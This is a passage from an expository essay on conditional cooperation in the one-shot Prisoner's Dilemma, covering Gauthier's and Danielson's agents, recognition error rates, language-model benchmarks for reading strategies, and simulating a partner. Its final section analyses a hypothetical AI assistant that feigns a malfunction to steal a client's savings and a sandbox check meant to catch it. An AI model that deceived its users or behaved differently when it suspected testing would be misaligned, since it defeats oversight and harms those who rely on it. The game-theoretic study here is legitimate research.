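# How Predicting Partners and Revealing Decision Rules Can Make Conditional Cooperation Fail

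## What a conditional cooperator needs to know and to show

Conditional cooperation means cooperating only with partners who will cooperate in return. It interests moral philosophers and game theorists (who study choices whose results depend on what others choose) because two agents who each do what is best for themselves can both end up worse off than two who hold back, and conditional cooperation promises a way out. An agent that cooperates with everyone is easy to exploit, while one that cooperates with nobody loses the benefits of working together. A conditional cooperator tries to avoid both losses by distinguishing partners who will cooperate from those who won't. To do this, it has to predict what a partner will do, and a partner who is also a conditional cooperator has to be able to predict what it will do.

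The subject in its present form goes back to the philosophers David Gauthier and Peter Danielson. Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even people with no concern for each other have reason to become conditional cooperators. A few years later, Danielson rebuilt Gauthier's agents as computer programs and had them play against one another.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

Both of them worked with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the Rand Corporation in 1950 and that is named after Albert Tucker's story of two prisoners. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*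 entry, any payoffs create the dilemma as long as a player does best by defecting alone, second best when both cooperate, third best when both defect, and worst by cooperating alone.

A player does better by defecting, whatever its partner does. If the partner cooperates, defecting brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the partner defects, defecting brings 1 and cooperating brings 0. Game theorists therefore say that defection dominates cooperation. A player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way. Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

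The argument holds the partner's move fixed while the player's own move varies, an assumption that matters for everything else here. It is right when neither player has any information about the other's decision rule (what the other does in response to each kind of partner), but wrong if the partner's move depends on the player's own.

The simplest way to create such a dependence is to let one player go first. David Hume described this case in the eighteenth century. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. The farmer who moves second has four rules to choose from: always help, never help, do what the neighbour did, or do the opposite. If the second farmer's rule is to do what the neighbour did, and the neighbour knows it, the neighbour gets 3 by helping and 1 by refusing, so defection no longer dominates.

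Hume's farmers lose their harvests anyway. Once the first farmer has helped, the second gets 5 by refusing to return the help and only 3 by returning it. The first farmer expects this and doesn't help, so both get 1. The only equilibrium (a pair of rules from which neither player gains by changing its own alone) is for the first farmer to refuse and the second to have the rule of never helping. Cooperation would therefore require more than one player seeing the other's move. The first farmer would have to see the second's rule, and the second would have to keep to that rule after being helped.

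Nigel Howard, who was probably the first to study rules of this sort systematically, arranged them in levels. At the lowest level, each player simply cooperates or defects. At the next, one player chooses among the four rules for responding to the other's move. At the level above that, the other player chooses how to respond to each of those four rules, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, one player imitates, and the other cooperates with an imitator but defects against a partner using any of the other three rules. Each player gets 3. The imitator would get 1 by switching to constant defection, and 0 by switching to constant cooperation or to doing the opposite of its partner. The partner would get 1 by defecting.

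It is less clear what two actual players should learn from this. One of them has to be the imitator, and nothing in the game determines which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also raises a deeper worry about the whole approach. If a player's rule is only a visible intention, why should anyone expect the player to follow it when ignoring it would bring a higher payoff?

### Four kinds of agent

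Gauthier met the worry by treating the choice as one between dispositions rather than single moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* entry, he wanted to answer the sceptic who asks why anyone should be moral, without assuming that people care about each other. Agreements to cooperate tend to produce a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each person does best by cheating while the others keep their part. Gauthier called an agent who reasons this way a straightforward maximizer. He contrasted it with the constrained maximizer, who keeps agreements to cooperate with partners of the same disposition and so has access to bargains that a known cheat does not.

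Robert Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* gives a more exact account. A joint strategy is a combination of actions, one for each player. The cooperative joint strategy is the one the players would have agreed on if they could have negotiated binding contracts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both players cooperate. A constrained maximizer plays its part of this joint strategy provided it has assurance that the others will play theirs. Nearly all the difficulties of conditional cooperation arise from this need for assurance.

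Some critics, Ken Binmore among them, have held that Gauthier's proposal conflicts with the basic logic of game theory, since a rational player must follow its payoffs. Sugden thinks this is a mistake. On his reading the payoffs record what a player would prefer when choosing among outcomes alone, and it remains an open question what a rational player with those preferences does when another player is involved. That leaves Gauthier's claim in need of a defence, but it does clear it of incoherence. (Gauthier himself later changed the picture. In an article of 2013 he described rational agents as cooperators who look for an outcome that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, and no longer as maximizers under a constraint.)

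Danielson proposed a stricter conditional cooperator than the constrained maximizer. The constrained maximizer checks whether its partner would cooperate in return for cooperation. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator also checks whether the partner would defect in return for defection, and it cooperates only if both are true. The second check rules out partners who would cooperate even if it defected.

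The unconditional cooperator, who cooperates with everyone, is the fourth agent. The table gives the points each agent earns in a single game, assuming every agent can read every other agent's rule with certainty.

| Agent | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a straightforward maximizer | Against a constrained maximizer | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
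| Straightforward maximizer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Constrained maximizer | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The two conditional cooperators earn the same against every partner except the unconditional cooperator. A constrained maximizer sees that this partner will cooperate and cooperates too. A reciprocal cooperator sees that the partner would cooperate no matter what, so it defects and gets 5 points. An agent that met one partner of each kind would collect 6 points as an unconditional cooperator, 8 as a straightforward maximizer, 10 as a constrained maximizer and 12 as a reciprocal cooperator. Without unconditional cooperators in the population, both conditional rules would earn 7, so Danielson's extra question helps only when there are unconditional cooperators to exploit.

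Under these definitions, if two agents each cooperate on condition that the other would, it is not obvious that either would ever move. Danielson addressed this by writing the agents as programs, which can contain lines that allow other programs to read and run them. Some pairs of programs then wait on each other forever, but he wrote approximations of both conditional cooperators that cooperate with their own copies. If the constrained maximizer and its partner reach a decision, the constrained maximizer seems sure to get at least the 1 point for mutual defection.

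Programs also remove much of the worry about intentions. A person can announce a rule and then reconsider, but a program does what its code specifies, so a partner who has read the code knows what the program will do, as long as that code is what actually runs. The question then changes from how to play the Prisoner's Dilemma to how to design an agent that will play it well against the partners it is likely to meet. A good design must be able to reach a decision with many kinds of partner, including its own copies, and its decisions must earn a good payoff. Constant defection earns little against itself, since two constant defectors get only 1 each.

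### Transparent, translucent and opaque agents

The table is based on the assumption that all agents can read each other's decision rules, which Gauthier called transparency. Others can read a transparent agent's rule with certainty, an opaque agent's rule not at all, and a translucent agent's rule with better than chance accuracy but some mistakes. Nobody thinks that people are transparent, but we often predict each other successfully, which suggests that we are at least translucent. Firms or countries that have to deliberate in public before they act may be easier to read than individuals.

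The benefits of conditional cooperation depend heavily on how transparent the agents are. If two constrained maximizers are transparent, each is assured that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate and get 3. If both are opaque, neither can tell the other from a straightforward maximizer. Without some other ground for assurance, both defect and get 1, as two straightforward maximizers would. An opaque agent's rule cannot influence what its partner does, so the original argument for defection still applies.

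Translucent constrained maximizers sometimes recognize each other and cooperate, but they also make mistakes. A constrained maximizer will sometimes mistake a straightforward maximizer for another constrained maximizer and get 0, and it will sometimes turn down a partner who would have cooperated. Gauthier's full definition allows for these errors because it requires only a sufficiently high probability that the others will do their part. He also derived an inequality for how accurately agents must read each other before constrained maximization does better than straightforward maximization.

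There is some evidence that people read each other's dispositions less than Gauthier's argument requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma reports experiments by Orbell and Dawes with a version of the game in which players could also decline to play. People who meant to cooperate did better in this version than in the ordinary one, but their advantage did not seem to come from judging character. Players who expected cooperation appeared to expect it because they were inclined to cooperate themselves. A cooperator who assumes that others are like it will do well among cooperators, but the assumption does not protect it against a partner who is different.

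### Predicting a partner and being predictable

A conditional cooperator in a one-shot game must therefore predict its partner and let its partner predict it. These two requirements are easy to confuse because each player in the standard game must meet both, but they separate in games where one player moves first.

A buyer pays a stranger for a used car today and is to receive the title tomorrow. The buyer moves first, so he has to predict what the seller will do. The seller doesn't have to predict anything, because the buyer has already paid. If the seller keeps both the money and the car, the buyer's rule of paying only honest sellers was sensible, but his prediction was wrong, and he gets 0 instead of the 1 he would have got by walking away.

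Suppose this time that, of the two farmers, the one whose corn ripens first is new to the district and would in fact return a day's work. The newcomer moves second and has nothing to predict, because by then the neighbour has either come to help or stayed away. But the newcomer has no way to show the neighbour that the help would be returned, so the neighbour reasonably stays at home. Both end with 1 point instead of 3, in Hume's words "for want of mutual confidence and security".

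Promises are a natural but weak remedy, as Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers shows. Each soldier must decide whether to stay at a mortar or run. If both stay, they hold off the enemy but are almost certain to be injured. If both run, the enemy captures them. If only one runs, that one escapes and the other dies. The soldiers could promise each other to stay, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) entry, such a promise is unlikely to be credible, and where it is credible it can be exploited. A soldier who means to stay may be unable to convince the other, and a soldier who is convinced may die because the other ran. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that the two need some way of chaining themselves to their mortars, and that moral norms do this by committing them to keep promises and to punish people who break them.

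Being readable helps some agents and hurts others. A constrained maximizer gains 3 points from partners who would otherwise have defected. An unconditional cooperator loses all its points when its partner is a reciprocal cooperator, which would have had to be more careful with a partner it could not read.

### Danielson's *Artificial Morality*

Danielson's *Artificial Morality* (1992) was an early attempt to study these questions by experiment. Danielson built what he called moral robots and entered them against amoral competitors in a tournament of games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, where the worst outcome comes when neither side gives way. The publisher's description emphasizes "communication, testing and copying of principles", where "principles" is Danielson's word for decision rules.

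Robert Axelrod had already run computer tournaments of a different game, in which programs met the same partner again and again. A program could answer a defection in one round with a defection in the next, and could learn about its partner by playing. In a single game there is no next round, so an agent has to know beforehand whatever it is going to know about its partner. An encyclopedia survey of the field, also titled *Artificial Morality*, singles out Danielson's book as early work in which he expected ethics to solve a problem that game theorists consider impossible, cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Later writers such as Binmore and Brian Skyrms expected less.

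The third part of Danielson's book includes a chapter called "Information and Its Costs", but in the table of four agents, every agent learns its partner's rule at no cost.

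## Mistaking an exploiter for a cooperator

A conditional cooperator can occasionally trust an exploiter and still benefit overall, because its rule also leads partners to cooperate who would have defected against a known cheat. Gauthier calculated how often it can make this mistake before the losses outweigh the gains.

Gauthier's first version of the argument left out this calculation. In a 1975 article, he held that a constrained maximizer does better because it has some chance of carrying out an agreement to cooperate, while a straightforward maximizer has none. Heath (1996), in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement*, pointed out that this chance has to be high enough to outweigh the agent's losses when partners exploit it. The philosopher Derek Parfit objected instead that Gauthier had assumed the two kinds of agent can tell each other apart, according to Uzan-Milofsky (2006),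 in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*. Gauthier dropped that assumption in *Morals by Agreement* and introduced translucent agents.

### Gauthier's inequality

Koons (1994) explains in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that among translucent agents, constrained maximizers are more likely than other agents to be taken for constrained maximizers, and those who are taken for them get more chances to cooperate. Whether these chances are worth the risk depends on the payoffs, how well agents read each other, and how many constrained maximizers there are.

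Suppose agents meet in random pairs and play one Prisoner's Dilemma. Scale the payoffs so that an exploiter gets 1 and its victim gets 0. Mutual defection is worth *u* to each player and mutual cooperation is worth *v*, which is more than *u* and less than 1. A share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers and the rest are straightforward maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, it takes its partner for another constrained maximizer with probability *q* and cooperates, and otherwise both defect. (In Gauthier's own definition of *q*, the straightforward maximizer must also recognize its victim. But a straightforward maximizer defects against everybody in this game, so only the victim's mistake matters.)

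Everyone can count on *u* as a starting point. A constrained maximizer gains *v* − *u* when it meets and recognizes one of its own kind, and loses *u* when a straightforward maximizer fools it. Its expected payoff is

$$u + rp(v-u) - (1-r)qu$$

A straightforward maximizer gains 1 − *u* when it meets a constrained maximizer and fools it. Its expected payoff is

$$u + rq(1-u)$$

Constraint pays when the constrained maximizer's payoff is larger. Subtracting *u* from both and dividing by *rq*(*v* − *u*) gives Gauthier's condition:

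$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-u}{v-u} + \frac{(1-r)u}{r(v-u)}$$

The left side measures how well the agents read each other. The first fraction on the right compares an exploiter's gain over mutual defection with a cooperator's gain over it. The second accounts for the exploiters that a constrained maximizer meets, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer.

The game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 fits this scale if we divide each payoff by 5, which makes *u* 0.2 and *v* 0.6. The first fraction is then 2. If half the population are constrained maximizers, the second fraction adds 0.5, so *p* must be more than 2.5 times *q*. If one in ten are, the second fraction adds 4.5, so *p* must be more than 6.5 times *q*. If one in a hundred are, *p* must be more than 51.5 times *q*.

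In this game *p*/*q* must exceed 2 even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, so reading others slightly better than chance is not enough. Opaque agents can never meet the condition, because they accept both kinds of partner equally often, which keeps *p*/*q* at 1 or below, while the first fraction is always greater than 1.

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. In an evenly split population, constrained maximizers average 1.7 points and straightforward maximizers 1.4. If only one agent in ten is a constrained maximizer, and *p* and *q* stay the same, constrained maximizers average 0.98 points and straightforward maximizers 1.08. The constrained maximizers then earn less than the 1 point they would get if everyone always defected. The two rules earn the same when constrained maximizers make up a fifth of the population. If agents tend to switch to whichever rule earns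 more, constrained maximization will spread from any share above a fifth and die out from any share below it. To spread from a very small share, constrained maximizers would have to be almost infallible at reading their partners.

### Trusting an exploiter and rejecting a cooperator

In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constrained maximizer loses 1 point by trusting an exploiter and usually loses 2 by rejecting a partner who was ready to cooperate with it. If it considers only its own losses, it should worry more about rejecting cooperators.

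Gauthier's definition makes a constrained maximizer quite trusting. On Mintoff's (1993) reading in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, a constrained maximizer cooperates whenever it expects to do better by cooperating than it would from mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, it cooperates with any partner who has more than a one in three chance of cooperating. If that chance is 40 percent, the agent averages 1.2 points, compared with 1 point from mutual defection, even though the partner will exploit it 60 percent of the time.

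An exploiter gains more from the mistake than its victim loses. Each time a constrained maximizer trusts an exploiter, it gives up 1 point and the exploiter gains 4. The exploiter's larger gain doesn't add to the victim's loss, but it makes exploitation a more attractive rule, which is why *q* has such a large effect in Gauthier's condition.

An agent can't simply reduce both errors at once, because it has to judge its partner from cues such as a face, a reputation or a piece of code, and some exploiters give off the same cues as some cooperators. If it requires stronger evidence before it cooperates, it will turn away more exploiters but also more cooperators. Suppose a lenient reading of the cues gives a *p* of 0.8 and a *q* of 0.3, and a strict reading gives a *p* of 0.4 and a *q* of 0.05. The table shows the average points per game.

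| Share of constrained maximizers | Reading | Constrained maximizer gets | Straightforward maximizer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | Lenient | 1.65 | 1.60 |
| One half | Strict | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| One tenth | Lenient | 0.89 | 1.12 |
| One tenth | Strict | 1.04 | 1.02 |

When constrained maximizers are rare, they need to be strict, because lenient reading leaves them worse off than exploiters. In the evenly split population, lenient reading is better for everybody, but exploiters do almost as well as constrained maximizers. Strict reading lowers the constrained maximizers' score by about a quarter of a point but gives them a much larger lead over exploiters. The better choice depends on whether the agents want to earn as much as possible now or to keep exploitation from spreading.

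Agents can reduce both errors by practicing reading their partners or by spending resources on a closer look. Gauthier thought people had good reason to develop this skill. As Uzan-Milofsky describes his view, *p* rises as both kinds of agent get better at detecting each other, while *q* stays the same. But Uzan-Milofsky objects that Gauthier says little about where this ability comes from or how it develops. Without such an explanation, it is hard to say why exploiters wouldn't get better at hiding just as quickly.

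Suspicion can also do more damage in a group than a calculation about pairs suggests. Uzan-Milofsky imagines athletes who have all agreed to compete without steroids. One athlete begins to suspect a rival of using them. The athlete can't race clean against the honest competitors and doped against the suspect, because there is only one race. Suspecting one exploiter is therefore enough to make the athlete defect against everyone, including those who would have kept the agreement, and any of them may have the same suspicion. Gauthier's constrained maximizers avoid this difficulty only when they can deal with each partner separately.

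### Accidental exploitation

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) improved Gauthier's argument by allowing for accidental exploitation and examining what values the measures of translucency can take, but he argued that even the improved version fails.

The derivation above assumes that when two constrained maximizers meet, they either both cooperate or both defect. But one may recognize the other without being recognized. It then cooperates while its partner, which mistakes it for an exploiter, defects. The partner gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0, though neither set out to exploit anyone.

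This also limits how high *p* can be. If each constrained maximizer recognizes another nine times out of ten, and their judgments are independent, both are right in only 81 percent of meetings. Exactly one is right in 18 percent, and neither is in 1 percent. An agent that estimates its chance of mutual cooperation from its own accuracy alone will therefore set it too high.

Surprisingly, the accidents don't always count against constrained maximization. Each of the two agents is as likely to be the accidental exploiter as the victim, so a one-sided meeting is worth an average of 1/2 on Gauthier's scale. If *s* is the probability of such a meeting between two constrained maximizers, the constrained maximizer's expected payoff changes by

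$$rs\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-u\right)$$

In the game used here, this mistake raises the two agents' average score to 2.5 points, from the 1 point each would get from mutual defection. The exploiter gets 5 points and the other agent gets none. But in games where mutual defection gives each agent more than half of what an exploiter gets, the mistake lowers the average.

### Rule-followers and rational choosers

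Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's agent takes *r*, the share of constrained maximizers, as given when choosing the rule that will earn the most. Franssen argues that this describes a single rational agent entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If the others are also rational, they are choosing their rules at the same time and for similar reasons, so there is not yet a share to take as given. He concludes that two rational agents facing each other will both choose constrained maximization only under "very demanding assumptions".

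The difference shows up even when the agents read each other fairly well. Let *p* be 0.8 and *q* be 0.2 again, and let two agents each choose a rule before they play. If both choose constraint, they expect 2.6 points each. If only one does, it expects 0.8 and the other expects 1.8. If neither does, both get 1. Each agent does best by matching the other's choice, so both choosing constraint and both choosing straightforward maximization are equilibria, and the agents can't tell from the payoffs which one they will reach. Constraint is worth choosing if the other agent is more than 20 percent likely to choose it. This threshold equals the break-even share of a fifth in the population, but an agent can observe a population, whereas here it has to guess what the other agent will choose while the other agent is guessing the same about it.

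Heath adds that good detection is not enough in this situation, because everyone must also know how good everyone else is at it and know that the others know. Without this shared knowledge, the problem of which rule to choose has no solution.

Mintoff sets out a similar complaint. Gauthier distinguishes choices in a fixed environment from choices that have to respond to other people's choices. He treats the decision to cooperate as the responsive kind, but the decision about what sort of agent to be as if the environment were fixed. Mintoff finds a possible answer in a passage where Gauthier calls the choice among dispositions "a heuristic device". On this view, nobody literally chooses a disposition, and we imagine the choice to find out which disposition it is rational to have. Mintoff doubts that this is enough, because how good a disposition is also depends on everyone else's dispositions,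 which Gauthier would still be holding fixed.

A better reply is to accept Franssen's description and ask how much it weakens Gauthier's argument. People usually acquire their habits of cooperation long before they meet a particular partner, and a program has its rule from the moment someone writes it. In these cases *r* is a fact about the population, and we can correctly use Gauthier's inequality to work out whether anyone would gain by changing. The inequality shows that a population of constrained maximizers can be stable if they read each other well enough, but not how such a population would arise from agents who start with no rule, and those are the agents Gauthier wanted to persuade to be moral. His argument still explains when conditional cooperation lasts, but it is a much weaker answer to the sceptic.

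Whether such agents are merely following rules is a separate question. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, had already distinguished two things that a disposition to constraint might be. It might be a fixed mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it wants at the time, or it might be a change in what the agent wants, so that it now prefers to cooperate with partners who have the same preference. MacIntosh favours the change in preferences. An agent that has changed in this way is rational in the ordinary sense when it cooperates, because it is doing what it most prefers, but for the same reason it is no longer constraining itself. The proposal also doesn't help Franssen's two choosers, because each still has to guess whether the other will acquire the preference.

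### How well language models read a decision rule

Gauthier had no measurements of *p* or *q*. They are easier to measure when the partner is a program, because the reader can see the partner's whole decision rule and an experimenter can run the program to check whether the reader was right. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models this way with a benchmark called SPARC.

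Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner took 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave a model the source code of one program and asked it to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. They got the correct answers by running the programs. To keep models from relying on helpful names, they made a masked version of each program, without comments and with meaningless class names, and an obfuscated version in which every name was a random string.

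The best model was o4-mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025. It was correct on 87.6 percent of the original programs, 88 percent of the masked ones and 84.2 percent of the obfuscated ones. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 82 and 85 percent on all three. Some weaker models did worse than a coin toss when they had to answer at once, but improved greatly when they could reason step by step first. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2 to 79.7 percent on the original programs. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are probably well below what a current model could achieve.

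An accuracy of 88 percent sounds high, but Gauthier's condition is sensitive to small differences. Imagine agents that are right 88 percent of the time about constrained and straightforward maximizers alike, with independent errors. Two constrained maximizers would then recognize each other 77 percent of the time, and an exploiter would fool one of them 12 percent of the time. The ratio is about 6.45. That is ample in an evenly split population, but falls just short of the 6.5 needed when one agent in ten is a constrained maximizer. At 84.2 percent, the score on obfuscated code, the ratio drops to about 4.5. (The real errors may not divide so evenly. A model that rarely trusts an exploiter and often rejects a cooperator could have the same overall score as one that does the opposite.)

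Taken together, the models were significantly less accurate on programs that make random choices. This is partly because even someone who understands such a program perfectly could give the wrong answer about a particular run. For example, a program that defects with a probability of one in ten each round completes ten rounds without defecting about 35 percent of the time.

SPARC also covers only part of the information a conditional cooperator needs. An unconditional cooperator and a strategy that answers defection with defection can both pass as cooperative, because neither defects against a partner that always cooperates. This is not a problem for a constrained maximizer, which cooperates with both, but it is for Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, whose choice depends on how the partner would respond to defection. Most contributors to the library also had no reason to write misleading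 code, unlike some of the models in the same paper's contests between programs.

### From reading a partner to acting on it

In Gauthier's calculation, an agent cooperates when it recognizes a cooperator and protects itself when it recognizes an exploiter. Real agents may read a partner correctly and still respond poorly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found this in language models that negotiated the sale of a car.

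The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including the price, the delivery date and the warranty, and each had private preferences over them. Depending on the condition, the researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither. They ran 100 negotiations in each condition with the model Qwen3-235B and repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1. They also read the models' written reasoning to see what each agent believed about its partner.

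Informed agents identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but this didn't reliably help them. When only the seller knew what the buyer wanted, the buyer did better than when neither side was informed, and the seller did worse. Sellers tended to give buyers what they valued without asking for enough in return. Each side's result was scored from 0 for walking away to 1 for its ideal deal. The combined score rose only from 1.096 when neither side was informed to 1.148 when both were. The first price mentioned influenced the final agreement more than the agents' actual preferences did. Cosentino and colleagues then required the agents to state before every offer what they would concede and what they wanted for it. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient.

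A car sale isn't a Prisoner's Dilemma, and knowing what a partner wants is different from knowing its decision rule. The result still matters for how to use a score like SPARC's, because Gauthier's *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and succeed in cooperating. DeepSeek-R1 predicted well what a program would do, and as a negotiator it could describe what its partner wanted, but neither ability guarantees a good response. An agent that understands its partner and responds by conceding may even be easier to exploit than one that doesn't understand its partner at all.

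Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built the response into the agent. Their Bayesian Reciprocator keeps a running estimate of what each partner cares about: only itself, everyone equally, or other Bayesian Reciprocators. It then values a partner's payoff in proportion to its belief that the partner is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If that belief is *b*, the agent maximizes

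$$\text{own payoff} + b \times \text{partner's payoff}$$

Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to give a partner 3. Giving is worth −1 + 3*b*, so the agent gives if *b* is above one third. If the partner would get 10 points instead, the agent gives if *b* is above one tenth. The agent therefore needs less evidence to trust a partner when cooperation would create more value, which is a sensible way to balance the risk of trusting an exploiter against the risk of rejecting a cooperator.

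It also accounts for why a partner might have refused to give. If Alice keeps her point after Bob has been generous, Bob concludes she is probably selfish. If she keeps it after Bob kept his, she may be selfish or she may be a Bayesian Reciprocator who has lost confidence in him, and Bob remains unsure which. This helps with accidental exploitation, where a cooperator that has misread its partner behaves exactly like an exploiter.

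Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put these agents into simulated populations with selfish agents and unconditional altruists. Every interaction had different payoffs, and agents sometimes made random errors. More successful types became more common over time. The Bayesian Reciprocator recognized selfish partners quickly, but it took much longer to tell other Bayesian Reciprocators from altruists, since both are usually generous. This delay benefits altruists, because once the Bayesian Reciprocator is certain that a partner is an altruist, it puts no value on that partner's payoff, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator defects against unconditional cooperators. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the Bayesian Reciprocator outcompeted the standard fixed strategies and sustained cooperation under a wider range of conditions and error rates.

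These results depend on agents being able to learn from behavior they observe. Cooperation evolved when partners met repeatedly, or when they met once but others could watch. In a single game with a stranger, the Bayesian Reciprocator has only its starting belief that half of all strangers are like itself. If helping means giving up 1 point so that the partner gains 3, that belief is high enough for it to help everyone, including every selfish agent it meets.

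## The price of checking a partner

An agent that is unsure about a stranger can sometimes spend resources to find out more. An employer can call a job candidate's former boss, and anyone who has a program's source code can run a copy to see what it does. If the check is always accurate, an agent that uses it can't mistake an exploiter for a cooperator, so Gauthier's *q* drops to zero. But an agent that always finds its partners honest has little reason to keep spending resources on checks, and its partners may know this.

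### Alice and the AI assistant

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. The company Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the AI cooperates, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split equally. If the AI defects, it pretends to malfunction and siphons off all $150,000. Alice can also decline the offer, and then neither side gains anything.

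If Alice trusts the AI, she either gains $25,000 or loses $100,000, so she breaks even on average if it defects one time in five. But Bobble gets six times as much from robbing a trusting client as from serving her, so Alice expects the AI to defect, and she walks away.

Bobble then shares some of the AI's code. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) and learn what it will do. If it will cooperate, she trusts it. Otherwise, she walks away. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the AI either can't tell whether it is in the sandbox or can't change its behavior in response.

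In an equilibrium where Alice checks the AI, both she and Bobble have to choose their actions partly at random. If the AI were certain to cooperate, Alice would do better to trust it without checking and save the $7,000. But if she always did that, Bobble would do better to have the AI defect.

Let *d* be the probability that the AI defects and *k* the fee, with all amounts in thousands of dollars. Alice's average gain from trusting blindly is

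$$25(1-d) - 100d = 25 - 125d$$

and her average gain from checking first is

$$25(1-d) - k$$

Alice will mix the two only if they are equally good, which requires *d* = *k*/100. With a fee of $7,000, the AI must defect 7 percent of the time.

Bobble has to be indifferent too. If the AI cooperates, Bobble gets 25 whether Alice checks or not. If it defects, Bobble gets 150 when Alice trusts blindly and nothing when she checks. Cooperation and defection are equally good for Bobble if Alice trusts blindly with probability 25/150, or 1/6, so she checks with probability 5/6.

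On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both would have gained nothing without the check. Alice would have gained $8,750 more with a perfectly reliable AI. She pays about $5,830 of this difference in fees and misses $1,750 in profit when the AI defects. The remaining $1,170 is her average loss of savings, because slightly more than 1% of the time she trusts the AI without checking and it takes them.

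The check makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because there is also a second type of equilibrium in which the check changes nothing. If the AI defects at least 72 percent of the time, a check would find a cooperative AI too rarely to earn back the $7,000. Alice walks away without checking, and Bobble has no reason to change the AI because she won't hire it anyway. Lowering the fee doesn't remove this problem. Kovařík and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which neither player randomizes remains an equilibrium at every fee down to zero.

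### What the check is worth

The value of information is how much better Alice does by learning the AI's move before she chooses, leaving out the fee. Without the check she would take the better of trusting blindly and walking away, so its value is

$$25(1-d) - \max(25-125d,\ 0)$$

If the AI defects less than 20 percent of the time, Alice would trust it without a check, so checking helps by protecting her savings. If it defects more often, she would walk away unless she could check, so checking helps by finding the occasions when she could make a profit. The check is worth the most, $20,000, when the AI defects exactly 20 percent of the time, so Alice won't pay a higher fee whatever she believes about the AI.

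If Alice checks only some of the time, the check must be worth exactly its fee, because she would always buy it if it were worth more and never if it were worth less. This equality determines how often the AI defects.

| Fee | How often the AI defects | How often Alice checks | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 5/6 | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 5/6 | $16,250 | $25,000 |
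| $15,000 | 15% | 5/6 | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| $21,000 | 20% or more | Never | $0 | $0 |

One might expect Alice to check more often as checking gets cheaper, but she doesn't. How often she checks depends on how much Bobble could gain by cheating her, which has nothing to do with the fee. If defection brought Bobble $50,000 instead of $150,000, she could trust the AI blindly half the time. A lower fee makes the AI defect less often instead. Each $1,000 off the fee is worth $1,250 to Alice and nothing to Bobble. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Apart from a finite number of threshold fees where an equilibrium can change abruptly, the player who simulates keeps the same strategy as the fee changes, while the other player's strategy changes in a straight line. (They also describe games in which being able to simulate a partner leaves the simulator worse off.)

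Alice benefits from the check because her best response to a cooperative AI is to trust it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a straightforward maximizer defects whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing from learning the partner's move. Checking is useful in that game only to an agent whose rule is to cooperate with cooperators.

The sandbox also has to reveal exactly what the AI will do, even if the AI chooses at random. If the AI could randomise again after the check, Alice would learn only how likely it was to defect. She would then trust an AI that defected 19 percent of the time, because doing so would still earn her $1,250 on average. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) compares the two kinds of check and finds that neither is always better for the players' combined welfare. A check that reveals only probabilities can increase cooperation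 when the simulator can trust its partner partially. For example, Alice might give a riskier AI less money to manage, which would give Bobble a reason to make it safer. But this kind of check fails to foster cooperation if the partner sees the simulator's move before making its own.

### Free-riding on agents who check

Alice pays to protect only herself. In a larger population, agents who check their partners also protect others, because they make exploitation less profitable.

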